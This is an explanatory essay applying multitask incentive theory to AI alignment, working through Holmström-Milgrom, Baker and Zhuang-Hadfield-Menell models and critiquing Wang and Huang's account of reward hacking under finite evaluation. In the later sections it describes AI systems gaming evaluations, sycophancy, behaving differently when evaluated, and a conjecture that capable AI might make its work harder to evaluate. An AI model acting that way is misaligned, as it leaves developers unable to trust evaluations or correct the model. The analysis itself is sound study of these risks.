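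Any constant offset, however small, fails this test. Suppose the owner gives the heating manager just two options: set the temperature the owner would want, or set it one degree higher. The manager always picks the second, so the owner would have done better to choose the first without asking. But the manager still runs the heating better than a fixed setting would. A principal can therefore usefully delegate a great deal to an agent with an offset, as long as the principal chooses what to delegate and knows roughly how large the offset is.

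### Misjudging the offset

People may not have a fair idea of what an AI would choose on a person's behalf. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports an experiment from January 2025 in which 300 people in the United States made nine economic choices for real money, such as how much to bet on a gamble or give to a stranger. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose for a human user. They saw the instructions the chatbot had received, and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of its average answer. The chatbot was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old.

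| Problem | People's average choice | People's average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given away, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100 | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens bet, out of 200, at better odds | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. On a scale where 0 means predicting the human average and 1 means predicting the AI's, the scores ran from 0.08 to 0.20. Participants also projected their own tastes onto the AI. Someone who gave away ten more of their 100 tokens than average predicted the AI would give about 3.5 more. Frequent AI users were no more accurate than the rest.

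In a follow-up that September, 300 new participants predicted other people's choices instead. They projected their own tastes to a similar degree, but their average predictions were considerably more accurate. He, Shorrer and Xia accept that newer models may behave more as people expect, but they think projection will last longer, because people with different preferences will keep making different predictions about the same AI.

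When penalties are squared and the user underestimates the AI's offset, the user hands over too many decisions, and a better-aligned AI can leave the user worse off. Suppose a user notices only half of any offset, and the alternative to the AI is the fixed action, which loses 0.083. An AI with an offset of 0.6 appears to have an offset of 0.3 and a loss of 0.09, so the user rejects it. An improved version with an offset of 0.5 has an apparent loss of 0.0625, so the user accepts it and actually loses 0.25.

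The same error affects the two remedies differently. At a score of 0.15, typical of the experiment, a designer would estimate an offset of 0.3 as only 0.045. The resulting cap of 0.955 is too loose, but the loss rises only from 0.054 to 0.068. A corrective reward based on the same estimate leaves an offset of 0.255 and a loss of 0.065, while the right reward would have eliminated both.

The experiment also casts doubt on whether there is a single offset to estimate. GPT-4o bet 20 tokens fewer than people did on the first gamble in the table and 31 more on the second. A designer who measured the gap on the first gamble and corrected for it by raising GPT-4o's bets would have moved them further from people's bets on the second.

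## Paying for what can be measured: multitask incentive theory

An agent with a shifted ideal point still takes account of everything the principal cares about. Kerr's 1975 article on rewarding A while hoping for B was about agents whose rewards left some of those things out. Kerr attributed this partly to managers' fondness for simple standards. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, a review of incentive theory (Gibbons 2001), picks out a second cause from Kerr's account, which is that some parts of a job are much more visible than others.

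Gibbons adds the later cases of Heinz and Sears. Heinz, the food company, gave its division managers a bonus only if earnings had risen since the year before. The managers delivered steady growth by shifting the dates of shipments and paying for services they had not yet received. Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profit on repairs that customers authorised, and mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs. Sears dropped the scheme in 1992.

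Performance pay can also work as intended. When a firm that installs car windscreens replaced salaries with payment per job, output rose, partly because the new scheme attracted faster workers. Gibbons suspects that few jobs are as narrow and easy to monitor as this one. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, defended the practice that Kerr had mocked, arguing that many organisations must serve two contradictory goals at once.

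To work out how much harm an incomplete reward does, economists needed a model that allowed for one. In their standard theory of incentives, measured output was everything the employer cared about apart from wages, so the theory, in Gibbons's words, "cannot even express Kerr's title".

### Two tasks competing for one agent's attention

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the agent receives a fixed wage plus a bonus of *k* for each unit of measured performance. The agent's personal cost depends only on total attention spent, so an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on another.

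Holmström and Milgrom's opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. The tests cover basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. An hour of test practice earns the teacher *k* and an hour of open discussion earns nothing, although both are equally tiring. A teacher who responds to the bonus should therefore spend every hour on test practice. The size of the bonus affects how many hours the teacher works in total, but even a small bonus is enough to end open discussion.

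A fixed wage avoids this, but only if the agent will do some work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to some limit and need an incentive only to go beyond it. Below that limit, an agent on a fixed wage doesn't mind how they divide their hours among tasks, so they are willing to divide them as the principal asks.

Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a homeowner who hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose the contractor is happy to work six hours a day for a fixed wage, and the value of a day's work is the square root of (hours spent on care × hours spent on speed). The homeowner asks for three hours of each and gets a value of 3. If the homeowner adds a bonus for finishing on time, the contractor may work eight hours instead of six but spend them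 all on speed, which makes the value zero. They prove that the best contract of this form in such a case has no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. They note that home remodelling contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, while commercial construction contracts often do, and they attribute the difference to commercial buyers being better able to specify and check quality.

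The proof depends on the contractor being willing to do some work without a bonus. A contractor who worked only for a bonus would produce no value under a fixed wage, and would still produce none with a bonus, because all the work would go to speed. The proof also depends on the unmeasured task being indispensable. If the value of the job were the hours of care plus the hours of speed, eight hours of fast, careless work would be worth more than six hours balanced between the two, and the bonus would be worth paying if the contractor did not require too much money for the extra two hours.

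Most jobs probably lie somewhere between these cases, with tasks that compete for attention but not completely. Let *t*₁ be a teacher's work on basic skills and *t*₂ the work on creative thinking, each unit of either being worth 1 to the school. Apart from pay, the teacher's own payoff is

*t*₁ + *t*₂ − *t*₁²/2 − *t*₂²/2 − *γt*₁*t*₂

The first two terms are the enjoyment of teaching, and the rest are the strain. The number *γ* sets how much more tiring work on one task makes the other. The table below shows the results for *γ* = 0.5 and a bonus of *k* on basic skills. The last column adds the teacher's own payoff to the value for the school and leaves out pay, which only moves money from one to the other.

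| Bonus *k* | Basic skills | Creative thinking | Value to the school | Combined net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2.17 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| First best | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 2.67 |

The best bonus is 0.5, half of what basic skills are worth, and it halves the work on creative thinking. A bonus of 1, which would be right if basic skills were the whole job, does no better than a plain salary. When the tasks compete less, at *γ* = 0.25, the best bonus rises to 0.75. Once *γ* exceeds 0.6, the school does best by giving up on creative thinking altogether, because in this example more basic skills can make up for the lack of it.

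Holmstrom and Milgrom found some support for the theory in how firms organise selling. Anderson and Schmittlein had found that electronic components firms tended to use their own employees, rather than independent representatives, where individual sales were hard to measure. In fast food, franchisees kept at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this difference to ownership, which gives franchisees a reason to protect the business's long-term value. A salaried manager on a strong bonus might neglect it. This evidence shows where firms use strong incentives, but not what would have happened if they had used them elsewhere.

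A principal may also be able to choose an agent whose tastes make up for what the measure misses. Chaigneau (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, shows that firms do best to hire managers with a bias towards whatever is poorly measured, because the firm can then reward the well-measured part strongly without the manager neglecting the rest. Suppose the teacher in the table enjoys each unit of work on creative thinking twice as much. With a bonus of 1, this teacher does 1.33 units of each task, the same as in the first best. *The Value of Non Value Maximizing Managers* (2026) also concludes that a large financial bonus need not mean that a manager cares only about money, since the bonus may be there to balance a strong concern for something else.

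### The angle between what is valued and what is measured

The economist George Baker, and before him the accounting researchers Feltham and Xie, studied a version of the problem that gives a simple measure of how distorted an incentive is. In the form that Gibbons sets out, the agent puts effort *a*₁ into one task and *a*₂ into another, at a personal cost of

*a*₁²/2 + *a*₂²/2

With this cost function, effort on one task doesn't make the other more tiring, so paying more for one no longer draws effort away from the other. The agent also puts no effort into a task it isn't paid for.

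Suppose a unit of effort on either task is worth 1 to the principal, so the value weights are (1, 1), but the performance measure counts only the first task, so its weights are (1, 0). An agent who earns *k* per unit of measured performance chooses *a*₁ = *k* and *a*₂ = 0. The work is worth *k* and costs *k*²/2, so

net value = *k* − *k*²/2

In the first best, both efforts are 1, the work is worth 2 and costs 1, and the net value is 1.

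| Incentive strength *k* | Value of the work | Cost of effort | Net value | Net value if the measure counted both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | −4 | −8 |

The net value is highest at *k* = 1. At *k* = 4 the agent does four units of work on the first task, which are worth 4 but cost 8. The principal has to cover that cost through the fixed wage, or the agent won't take the job.

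The loss at *k* = 4 comes from wasted effort, although it resembles the damage done by an incomplete proxy. The second task gets no effort at any value of *k*, including zero, so a stronger incentive takes nothing away from it. The last column confirms this, since a complete measure with the same excessive incentive doubles the loss by making the agent overwork on both tasks. The value of the work, excluding the cost of effort, rises steadily with *k* under either measure.

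Omitting the second task has a separate cost, which is the difference between the 0.5 available at *k* = 1 and the first best of 1. Geometry gives its size. Draw the value weights and the measure's weights as two arrows from the same point, and let *θ* be the angle between them. Gibbons gives the best incentive strength as

*k* = (length of the value arrow ÷ length of the measure arrow) × cos *θ*

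*Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) shows that with this incentive and a risk-neutral agent, the principal and agent together get a share cos² *θ* of the first-best net value. The arrows (1, 1) and (1, 0) are 45° apart, so the share is one half. If the principal values ten attributes equally, the share is 90% when the principal can measure nine of them and 10% when the principal can measure only one. So in this model a well-chosen bonus on an incomplete measure never does worse than no bonus, which supports Boettger and Greer's point that rewarding A achieves something even when B gets no attention.

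Rewarding a worthless task can lose as much value as leaving a valuable one out of the measure. If only the first task has value but the measure counts both, the angle is again 45° and half of the first-best net value is lost. The best incentive is then *k* = 0.5, and half the agent's effort goes to the worthless task. If the measure counts only worthless work, the angle is 90° and the principal should offer no bonus.

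Baker used the model to show that, contrary to a common belief, a performance measure can move closely with what the principal values and still be a poor one. A division's earnings and its firm's share price may rise and fall together because the business cycle affects both, but a manager who earns a bonus on this year's earnings has no reason to invest for later years. Similarly, years of records from the office building could show that low heating bills go with comfortable occupants, because mild winters lead to both. A manager whose bonus depended on the bill would still turn the heating down.

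The angle is a reliable guide only when the tasks do not interact. Suppose that working on one task makes the other easier, so that *a*₁*a*₂/2 is subtracted from the agent's cost. A bonus on the first task then increases effort on the second as well. With value weights (1, 1) and measure weights (1, 0), the best bonus is now 1.5, and the agent does two units of the first task and one of the second. The share of the first best achieved rises from one half to three quarters, even though the angle between the weights is still 45°. Budde concludes that a principal should judge a measure by the actions it leads to, since a measure that looks distorted may produce nearly the right work.

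### Wang and Huang's model of AI evaluation

AI developers face the same problem when they train a system to score well on an evaluation. They call it reward hacking when the system gets a high score without doing what they intended. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to this setting and argue that reward hacking is bound to happen whenever the evaluation covers fewer attributes than the developer values.

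Their agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several attributes of its output, such as accuracy, clarity and brevity. More effort improves an attribute, with diminishing returns, and an attribute that gets no effort has a quality of zero. The principal gives each attribute a weight *w*. The evaluation gives a weight *r* to each attribute it covers. Wang and Huang assume that the agent behaves as if it were maximizing a mixture of the two:

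effective weight of a measured attribute = *λr* + (1 − *λ*)*w*

effective weight of an omitted attribute = (1 − *λ*)*w*

The number *λ*, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation, rather than the principal's own objective, drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang suggest estimating it by comparing how an AI behaves when it is under evaluation and when it is not. Holmstrom and Milgrom's agents do some unmeasured work because they enjoy it, and here the term (1 − *λ*)*w* takes the place of that enjoyment.

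Wang and Huang define an attribute's distortion index as its effective weight divided by its true weight *w*. The index is 1 − *λ* for every omitted attribute and higher for every measured one. Wang and Huang prove that omitted attributes therefore get no more effort than in the first best, and normally less, and that total value is lower.

The index is meant to help developers spot problems before they release a system. Suppose human raters struggle to tell uncomfortable truths from pleasing errors, so the evaluation gives user satisfaction a weight of 1.5 and accuracy a weight of 0.5, although the developer values both at 1. With *λ* = 0.5, the index is 1.25 for satisfaction and 0.75 for accuracy. Wang and Huang would predict sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Unlike an employer, an AI developer can often calculate the evaluation's weights, because it can inspect the reward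 model (the program that scores outputs in training).

A simple case with two equally valued attributes, only one of them measured, shows the size of the loss. Here *w* = *r* = 1, the quality of each attribute is the square root of the effort spent on it, and total effort is 1.

| *λ* | Effort on the measured attribute | Effort on the omitted attribute | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.414 |
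| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.342 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |

When the evaluation drives half of an AI's behaviour, the AI cuts its effort on the omitted attribute by more than half, but total value falls by only 5%. Even when the evaluation drives all of its behaviour, the principal keeps 71% of the best possible value. With square-root production, the share the principal keeps is the cosine of the angle between the true and effective weights. At *λ* = 1 the effective weights are (1, 0), so the angle is 45°, as before. The share is the cosine rather than its square because the budget fixes total effort, so a stronger incentive cannot make the agent overwork.

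The example also shows that Wang and Huang misread their index. They state that a measured attribute gets too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. At *λ* = 0.5 in the table, the measured attribute has an index of 1 but gets 0.80 of the effort instead of 0.50. If *r* were 0.9, the index would be 0.95 and the attribute would still get 0.78. Whether an attribute gets too much or too little effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other attributes, not on whether it is above 1. When the attributes have the same production function, as here, the index correctly ranks them from most neglected to most favoured relative to the first best.

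They also dismiss too quickly the idea of scoring an AI's work as a whole. They argue that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback and so leaves nearly everything uncontrolled. But in the table's example, a single score equal to the sum of the two qualities would lead the agent to split its effort evenly, whatever the value of *λ*. Baker's model gives the same answer, since a single measure whose weights match the principal's has an angle of zero. The difficulty with an overall score is choosing the right weights, which an evaluator can't do for attributes they can't observe.

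More effort does not make this agent worse for the principal, because a larger budget raises the effort on every attribute that gets any, including omitted ones. With a budget of 100, the best possible value is 14.14 and the value at *λ* = 0.5 is 13.42. Both values and the shortfall between them are ten times as large as with a budget of 1. However, Wang and Huang conjecture, with only a partial argument, that a sufficiently capable AI might start spending effort on making its work harder to evaluate, and that further capability beyond this threshold could lower the principal's value.

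### Tool use and the claim of unbounded hacking

Wang and Huang claim that each tool an AI agent uses, such as a web browser, a database or a program for running code, adds at least one new attribute, namely whether the AI uses it correctly. Pairs of tools add more, because the AI also has to pass the right output from one to the other in the right order. If every pair matters, *T* tools add at least *T* + *T*(*T* − 1)/2 attributes, which is 55 for ten tools and 5,050 for a hundred.

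Suppose the developer can run three checks per tool. The evaluation then covers 30 of the 55 attributes (55%) with ten tools, but only 300 of the 5,050 (6%) with a hundred, and coverage continues towards zero as the developer adds tools. To keep coverage from falling, spending on evaluation would have to grow with the square of the number of tools, which Wang and Huang consider unsustainable. This part of the argument is sound if most pairs of tools add an attribute that needs its own check.

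Wang and Huang's model doesn't support their conclusion that the severity of hacking increases "structurally and without bound". Quality cannot fall below zero, so total value cannot either, and the shortfall can never exceed the first-best value. Each omitted attribute also doesn't become more distorted as tools accumulate, since its index stays at 1 − *λ* however many others there are.

The shortfall need not even grow as coverage falls. Wang and Huang take it from their earlier result that distortion increases with the fraction of attributes omitted, but that result only establishes that some distortion exists. In the square-root example with *λ* = 0.5, a budget of 1 and a single measured attribute, the figures are:

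| Number of attributes | Coverage | Best possible value | Actual value | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1.414 | 1.342 | 0.073 |
| 5 | 20% | 2.236 | 2.121 | 0.115 |
| 100 | 1% | 10.000 | 9.952 | 0.048 |

With a hundred attributes, the measured one gets about 4% of the effort and the other 99 share the rest equally, which is almost what the principal wants. With three checks per tool, the shortfall also shrinks as a share of the best possible value, from 4.8% with ten tools to 2.4% with a hundred. An evaluation that covers almost nothing draws little of the agent's effort towards what it measures, so the agent's remaining concern for the principal's objective determines most of the allocation.

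That reassurance does not hold if the agent has no such concern (*λ* = 1). Only the measured attributes then get any effort, and with three checks per tool, the share of value lost rises from 26% with ten tools to 76% with a hundred. The share approaches 100% as more tools are added, which would be a very bad but still bounded outcome. Whether more tools make hacking worse therefore depends heavily on *λ*, and Wang and Huang report no measurements of it. They propose giving the same AI model larger and larger sets of tools and checking whether the attributes outside the evaluation get worse, but they have not run the experiment.

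*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, implements a simplified version of the index that drops *λ* and the two sets of weights. It estimates how well a set of tests covers each attribute and flags those with the least coverage. Scores run from 0 for the best-covered attribute towards 1 for one that the tests miss. For AI agents with tools, the library multiplies the score by a factor that grows with the number of tools. A score of 0.2 rises to 0.32 with three tools and would reach 1.31 with ten, but the library caps the result at 1. The factor is a rule of thumb, so the output is better suited to deciding what to test next than to predicting how much damage an AI will do.

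In both kinds of multitask model, once the agent's effort on an omitted attribute reaches zero, the agent cannot trade away more of that attribute to increase a measured one. For example, an employee can neglect the machines but cannot sell them for parts to raise this month's output. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem that the principal's losses have no limit depends on the agent being able to keep making such trades indefinitely.

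## The theorem that an incomplete proxy can drive value arbitrarily low

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the agent raises the proxy by using up whatever the proxy leaves out, and it continues until none is left.

In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) compared a system with an incomplete objective to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for but not what he wanted. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, accepted Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper. Its *Meta Review* (2020) recommended the paper for "formalizing accepted lore", despite doubts about how transparent the conditions were and how well they fit real systems.

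### The model

The principal cares about *L* attributes of the world. An outcome *z* is a list of *L* numbers, one for the level of each attribute. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this list a state, but it is something the agent changes, whereas the state in delegation theory is something the agent observes.) The model has three functions:

- The value of an outcome to the principal is *U*(*z*), which is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises.
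- The cost of an outcome is *C*(*z*), which is also continuous and also rises with every attribute. An outcome is affordable if *C*(*z*) ≤ 0, and this limit is the budget.
- The proxy depends on only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is less than *L*. It is continuous and rises with each attribute it mentions.

Each attribute also has a floor. A feasible outcome is one that is affordable and has no attribute below its floor.

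The agent starts at a feasible outcome and moves through other feasible outcomes, pushing the proxy towards the highest level it can reach. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the agent's route, speed or algorithm, so their results cover every optimisation method that eventually succeeds. The principal can change the world only through the agent. Unlike in delegation theory, the agent has no private information, and nobody is uncertain about anything. The principal's only difficulty is that the agent's objective is incomplete.

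### Omitted attributes end at their floors

Theorem 1 is that if the agent settles at some outcome, every omitted attribute is at its floor there.

Suppose the agent has raised the proxy as high as it can while some omitted attribute is still above its floor. Lowering that attribute slightly would reduce the cost, because cost rises with every attribute, but would not change the proxy, which doesn't include it. The agent could then raise an attribute that the proxy does include until the cost returned to its previous level. This would raise the proxy, which contradicts the assumption that it was already as high as possible.

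The argument holds at any rate of exchange between what the proxy measures and what it omits. An agent rewarded only for a low heating bill will let the house get ten degrees colder to save a cent, because its objective doesn't include comfort. A NeurIPS reviewer described the theorem using a direction D that makes more of everything else available, and wrote that "an optimal agent will move as far as possible along D".

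The "extreme values" in Russell's remark could be very high or very low. In this model they are always the lowest, because the attributes share one budget and lowering one leaves more for the others.

Neth points out that the proof uses only the fact that the proxy rises with the attributes it mentions, whether or not the principal values them. Suppose a principal cares only about *x* but tells the agent to maximise *y*, because *x* and *y* have usually gone together. The agent then drives *x* to its floor. However strong the correlation was, it disappears once the agent starts trading *x* for *y*.

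Theorem 1 doesn't establish that the principal is worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final outcome "may not even be suboptimal", since the best feasible outcome might also have the omitted attributes at their floors. How bad the outcome is depends on how low the floors are and how much the principal minds the attributes reaching them.

### Happiness and beauty

Neth's example of happiness and beauty lets us follow the agent step by step. As before, value is *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x* alone, and the budget is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. The best outcome has a value of about 6.64, with both attributes at about 3.32.

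Suppose the agent starts with both attributes at 2, which uses 8 of the 20 units in the budget, and spends the remaining 12 before taking anything from beauty. Suppose also that the floor of *y* is far below zero.

| Stage | Happiness *x* (the proxy) | Beauty *y* | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Unused budget all spent | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| First trades | 4.2 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| Later trades | 4.3 | −1.73 | 2.57 |
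| Later still | 4.32 | −5.23 | −0.91 |

Up to the second row, every change the agent makes benefits the principal. After that, each extra unit of happiness requires giving up more beauty than the one before. When *x* is 4 and *y* is 2, the agent gives up beauty at a rate of four units per unit of happiness. When *y* has fallen to −5, the rate is about 640 to one. The last step in the table raises the proxy by 0.02 and lowers value by almost 3.5, so a principal who watched only the proxy would see progress slowing down but not the loss of value.

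The theorems describe where the agent ends up if it keeps going, and Neth notes that they don't show how quickly it gets there. An agent that stopped at the second row, because it was weak or because somebody switched it off, would leave the principal with 6 instead of the original 4. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) has a similar result in a different framework. Unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true objective, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy will cause a catastrophe, and the principal would do better with an agent that had no information about the objective. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, some proxy will improve on present performance, however little information the principal can convey.

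An agent that keeps going stops only when *y* reaches its floor, so the floor determines how much the principal loses. The next table compares this agent with one that has a fixed offset. The second agent's ideal level of happiness is 3.82, half a unit more than the principal's, and it leaves the rest of the budget for beauty.

| Floor of *y* | Value when the agent maximises *x* | Shortfall | Value when the agent has an offset of 0.5 | Shortfall |
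|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 2.40 | 6.37 | 0.27 |
| −5 | −0.68 | 7.32 | 6.37 | 0.27 |
| −10 | −5.68 | 12.32 | 6.37 | 0.27 |

When the floor drops from 0 to −10, the first agent gives up ten units of beauty to raise happiness by only 0.07. The second agent could do the same but doesn't, because it already has as much happiness as it wants. The same is true of the squared penalties that Bergemann and colleagues use. Under full discretion the principal loses *b*², which does not depend on the worst action available.

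### When value can fall without limit

In this example, the principal's loss grows by one unit for each unit the floor falls. Theorem 2 gives the general condition under which every incomplete proxy causes a similar loss.

It relies on a definition. Optimisation is *u*-costly, for some number *u*, if value to the principal ends up at *u* or lower as the agent pushes the proxy to its limit. (If the agent keeps returning to the top without settling there, value must keep coming back down to *u* or lower.) Theorem 2 is then that, for a given value function *U* and cost function *C*, these two statements are equivalent:

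1. For every number *u*, the set of outcomes with *C*(*z*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*z*) ≥ *u* is compact.
2. For every number *u*, every proxy of the kind described above and every attribute *k* that the proxy omits, there is a number *B* such that if the floor of *k* is below *B*, optimisation is *u*-costly.

A set is compact if it includes its own boundary and fits inside a finite box. The sets in the first statement always include their boundaries because *U* and *C* are continuous, so the condition only requires that the outcomes within budget and worth at least *u* fit inside a box. Someone who keeps changing the world in the same way must then eventually exceed the budget or reach an outcome worth less than *u*. The condition does not involve the floors.

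The happiness and beauty example meets this condition. Neither attribute can exceed 4.32, since 2^4.32 is about 20. If the two must add up to at least *u*, neither can be below *u* − 4.32, so all the outcomes that reach *u* fit inside a square.

To see why the first statement implies the second, take *u* = 4. Because the feasible outcomes worth at least 4 fit inside a box, one of them has the highest proxy score. In the example, it is the outcome with *x* at 4.26 and *y* at −0.26. If the floor of *y* is below −0.26, which is the threshold *B* in this case, the agent can lower *y* a little more and use the freed resources to raise *x*, as in the proof of Theorem 1. The new outcome has a higher proxy score than any feasible outcome worth at least 4, so it must be worth less than 4. The same is true of every feasible outcome with a still higher score, and the agent moves toward those outcomes.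 The principal therefore gets an outcome worth 4.25 when the floor is at 0, but one worth less than 4 when the floor is at −1.

In the second statement, "arbitrarily low" means that for any level of value, there is a floor low enough that the agent will push the principal's value below that level. The loss is still finite in any particular case; with a floor at −10, for example, value stops falling at −5.68. A low floor on one omitted attribute is sufficient, even if the proxy omits many others and they all have high floors.

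The incomplete proxy drives value arbitrarily low because its highest scores all lie in an arbitrarily poor area of the space. The agent with an offset of 0.5 can reach the same area but never goes there. A NeurIPS reviewer summarised the theorem as roughly that the agent does arbitrarily badly "if there is an arbitrarily poor area of the space", which omits where the proxy's highest scores lie.

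Conversely, if the first statement fails, an agent can fully optimize at least one incomplete proxy without the principal's value falling below some fixed level, however low the floors are. In an example of Neth's, the budget is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, value is *x* + 2*y* and the proxy is *y*. Each unit of *x* that the agent gives up allows one more unit of *y*, which is worth twice as much, so feasible outcomes of high value extend without limit toward less *x* and more *y*. With the floor of *x* at 0, the agent ends with *y* = 5 and a value of 10. With the floor at −10, it ends with *y* = 15 and a value of 20. Theorem 1 still holds, since *x* goes to its floor in both cases, but here the principal benefits from a lower floor.

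If the proxy were *x* instead, the same principal would end up with 5 when the floor of *y* is 0 and −5 when it is −10. A principal with these values can therefore safely use an incomplete proxy by choosing the right attribute to mention. But when the compactness condition holds, no choice of attributes is safe if the floors of the omitted ones are low enough.

### Diminishing returns

Compactness is hard to check directly, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition that guarantees it. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as the extra value from a small increase in it, divided by the extra cost:

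sensitivity of attribute *i* = (∂*U*/∂*z*ᵢ) ÷ (∂*C*/∂*z*ᵢ)

Sensitivity is the value the principal gets from spending one more unit of budget on an attribute. In the second row of the happiness and beauty table, with *x* at 4 and *y* at 2, sensitivity is about 0.09 for happiness and 0.36 for beauty. Moving a little of the budget from beauty to happiness at that point loses four times as much value as it gains.

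Proposition 1 is that the sets in Theorem 2 are compact if three things are true:

- The sensitivity of each attribute never increases as the attribute rises, and approaches zero as the attribute grows very large.
- Value and cost are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute, so that the level of one attribute does not affect how much another is worth or what it costs.
- The extra cost of raising any attribute by a small amount never falls below some fixed positive rate.

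The first requirement is a form of diminishing returns. It can hold because the principal cares less about each additional unit of an attribute, because each additional unit takes more resources, or for both reasons.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove the proposition by considering an agent that moves in a straight line forever. Every increase in an attribute uses budget at no less than the fixed rate, so an agent that only raised attributes would eventually exceed the budget. It must therefore keep lowering some attributes to free up budget for raising others. The rising attributes add less and less value per unit of budget, while the falling ones lose at least as much per unit as they did at the start. Beyond some point, each transfer loses the principal more value than it gains. The gap doesn't close after that, so value falls without limit.

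The happiness and beauty example doesn't meet the third requirement. Lowering beauty from 3 to 2 frees four units of budget, but lowering it from −5 to −6 frees less than 0.02, and the amount approaches zero as beauty falls further. The sets are still compact, so the proposition's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

An example that does meet all three requirements has a budget of *x* + *y* ≤ 10 and a value of 2 − 2^−*x* − 2^−*y*. Each unit of either attribute uses one unit of the budget, but each further increase in an attribute adds less value and each further cut removes more. The best outcome is *x* = *y* = 5, with a value of 1.94. If an agent maximises *x* alone, the value is 1.0 when the floor of *y* is 0, −30 when it is −5, and −1,022 when it is −10. Value can therefore fall much faster than the omitted attribute when that attribute, like food or safety, matters more the less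 of it there is.

### A content-recommendation system

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that chooses what to show a website's users. Value to the designer is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, a budget that represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen.

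Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. The designer gives the system a proxy based on revenue and engagement quality. The system starts from a chronological or random ranking, which is good for diversity and well-being. In the simulation, value rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell repeated the simulation with every pair of attributes as the proxy, and each time the designer ended up worse off than at the start.

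Suppose, for illustration, that revenue and engagement quality both start at 2, diversity and well-being both start at 6, no attribute can fall below zero, and the proxy gives equal weight to the two attributes it includes.

| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.4 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
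| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The best feasible value is 20, with every attribute at 5. The system reaches this outcome and continues past it because the proxy can still rise by 40%. By the time diversity and well-being have fallen to 1, the designer has lost all the value gained since the start. At the end, the shortfall is 5.9 and the harm is 1.9. Including more attributes in the proxy would help. With equal weights, a proxy that covered three of the four attributes would end at a value of 17.3, and one that covered a single attribute would end at 10.

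This example does not quite fit Theorem 2, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as a case of the theorem. The theorem requires cost to rise with every attribute, and a sum of squares does so only when the attributes are positive. Lowering diversity from 0 to −1 adds 1 to the sum of squares, so it uses up budget instead of freeing it. The system would therefore leave diversity at 0 even if diversity could go much lower. In any case, no outcome within the budget is worth less than −20. The example shows an agent going past the best outcome and making the designer worse off, but it can't show a loss without limit. Replacing each square with an exponential, as in the happiness and beauty example, would fix this.

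### Omission, competition and a low floor

The loss in this model can be unlimited only if the proxy omits an attribute, that attribute shares a budget with the attributes in the proxy, and the floor is low. Changing the happiness and beauty example one feature at a time shows what each contributes.

Suppose first that the proxy mentions both attributes but gives happiness three times the weight it should have. The agent maximises 3*x* + *y* and stops with *x* at 3.91 and *y* at 2.32. The value is 6.23, close to the best possible 6.64, and lowering the floor of *y* makes no difference. Even a small weight on beauty makes the agent stop lowering *y* at some point, but that point can be very low. If beauty has only a thousandth of the weight of happiness, the agent stops with *y* at −5.6 and a value of −1.3.

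Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, studied proxies like these, which rise with every attribute the principal values but trade them off at the wrong rates. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible outcomes where raising one attribute requires lowering another. They showed that when the set of feasible outcomes is bounded, optimizing some proxy of this kind reduces the principal's value to a given level or below if and only if some point on the frontier has value that low. One of their examples is a restaurant run by an AI agent that cares about both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. With the wrong balance between the two, the agent buys the cheapest ingredients and sacrifices satisfaction completely.

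Cross and colleagues prove that some proxies that include every attribute still end up at the bottom of the frontier, but they note that they have not shown such proxies to be likely. Omitting an attribute is worse in this respect, because every proxy that does so drives that attribute to its minimum.

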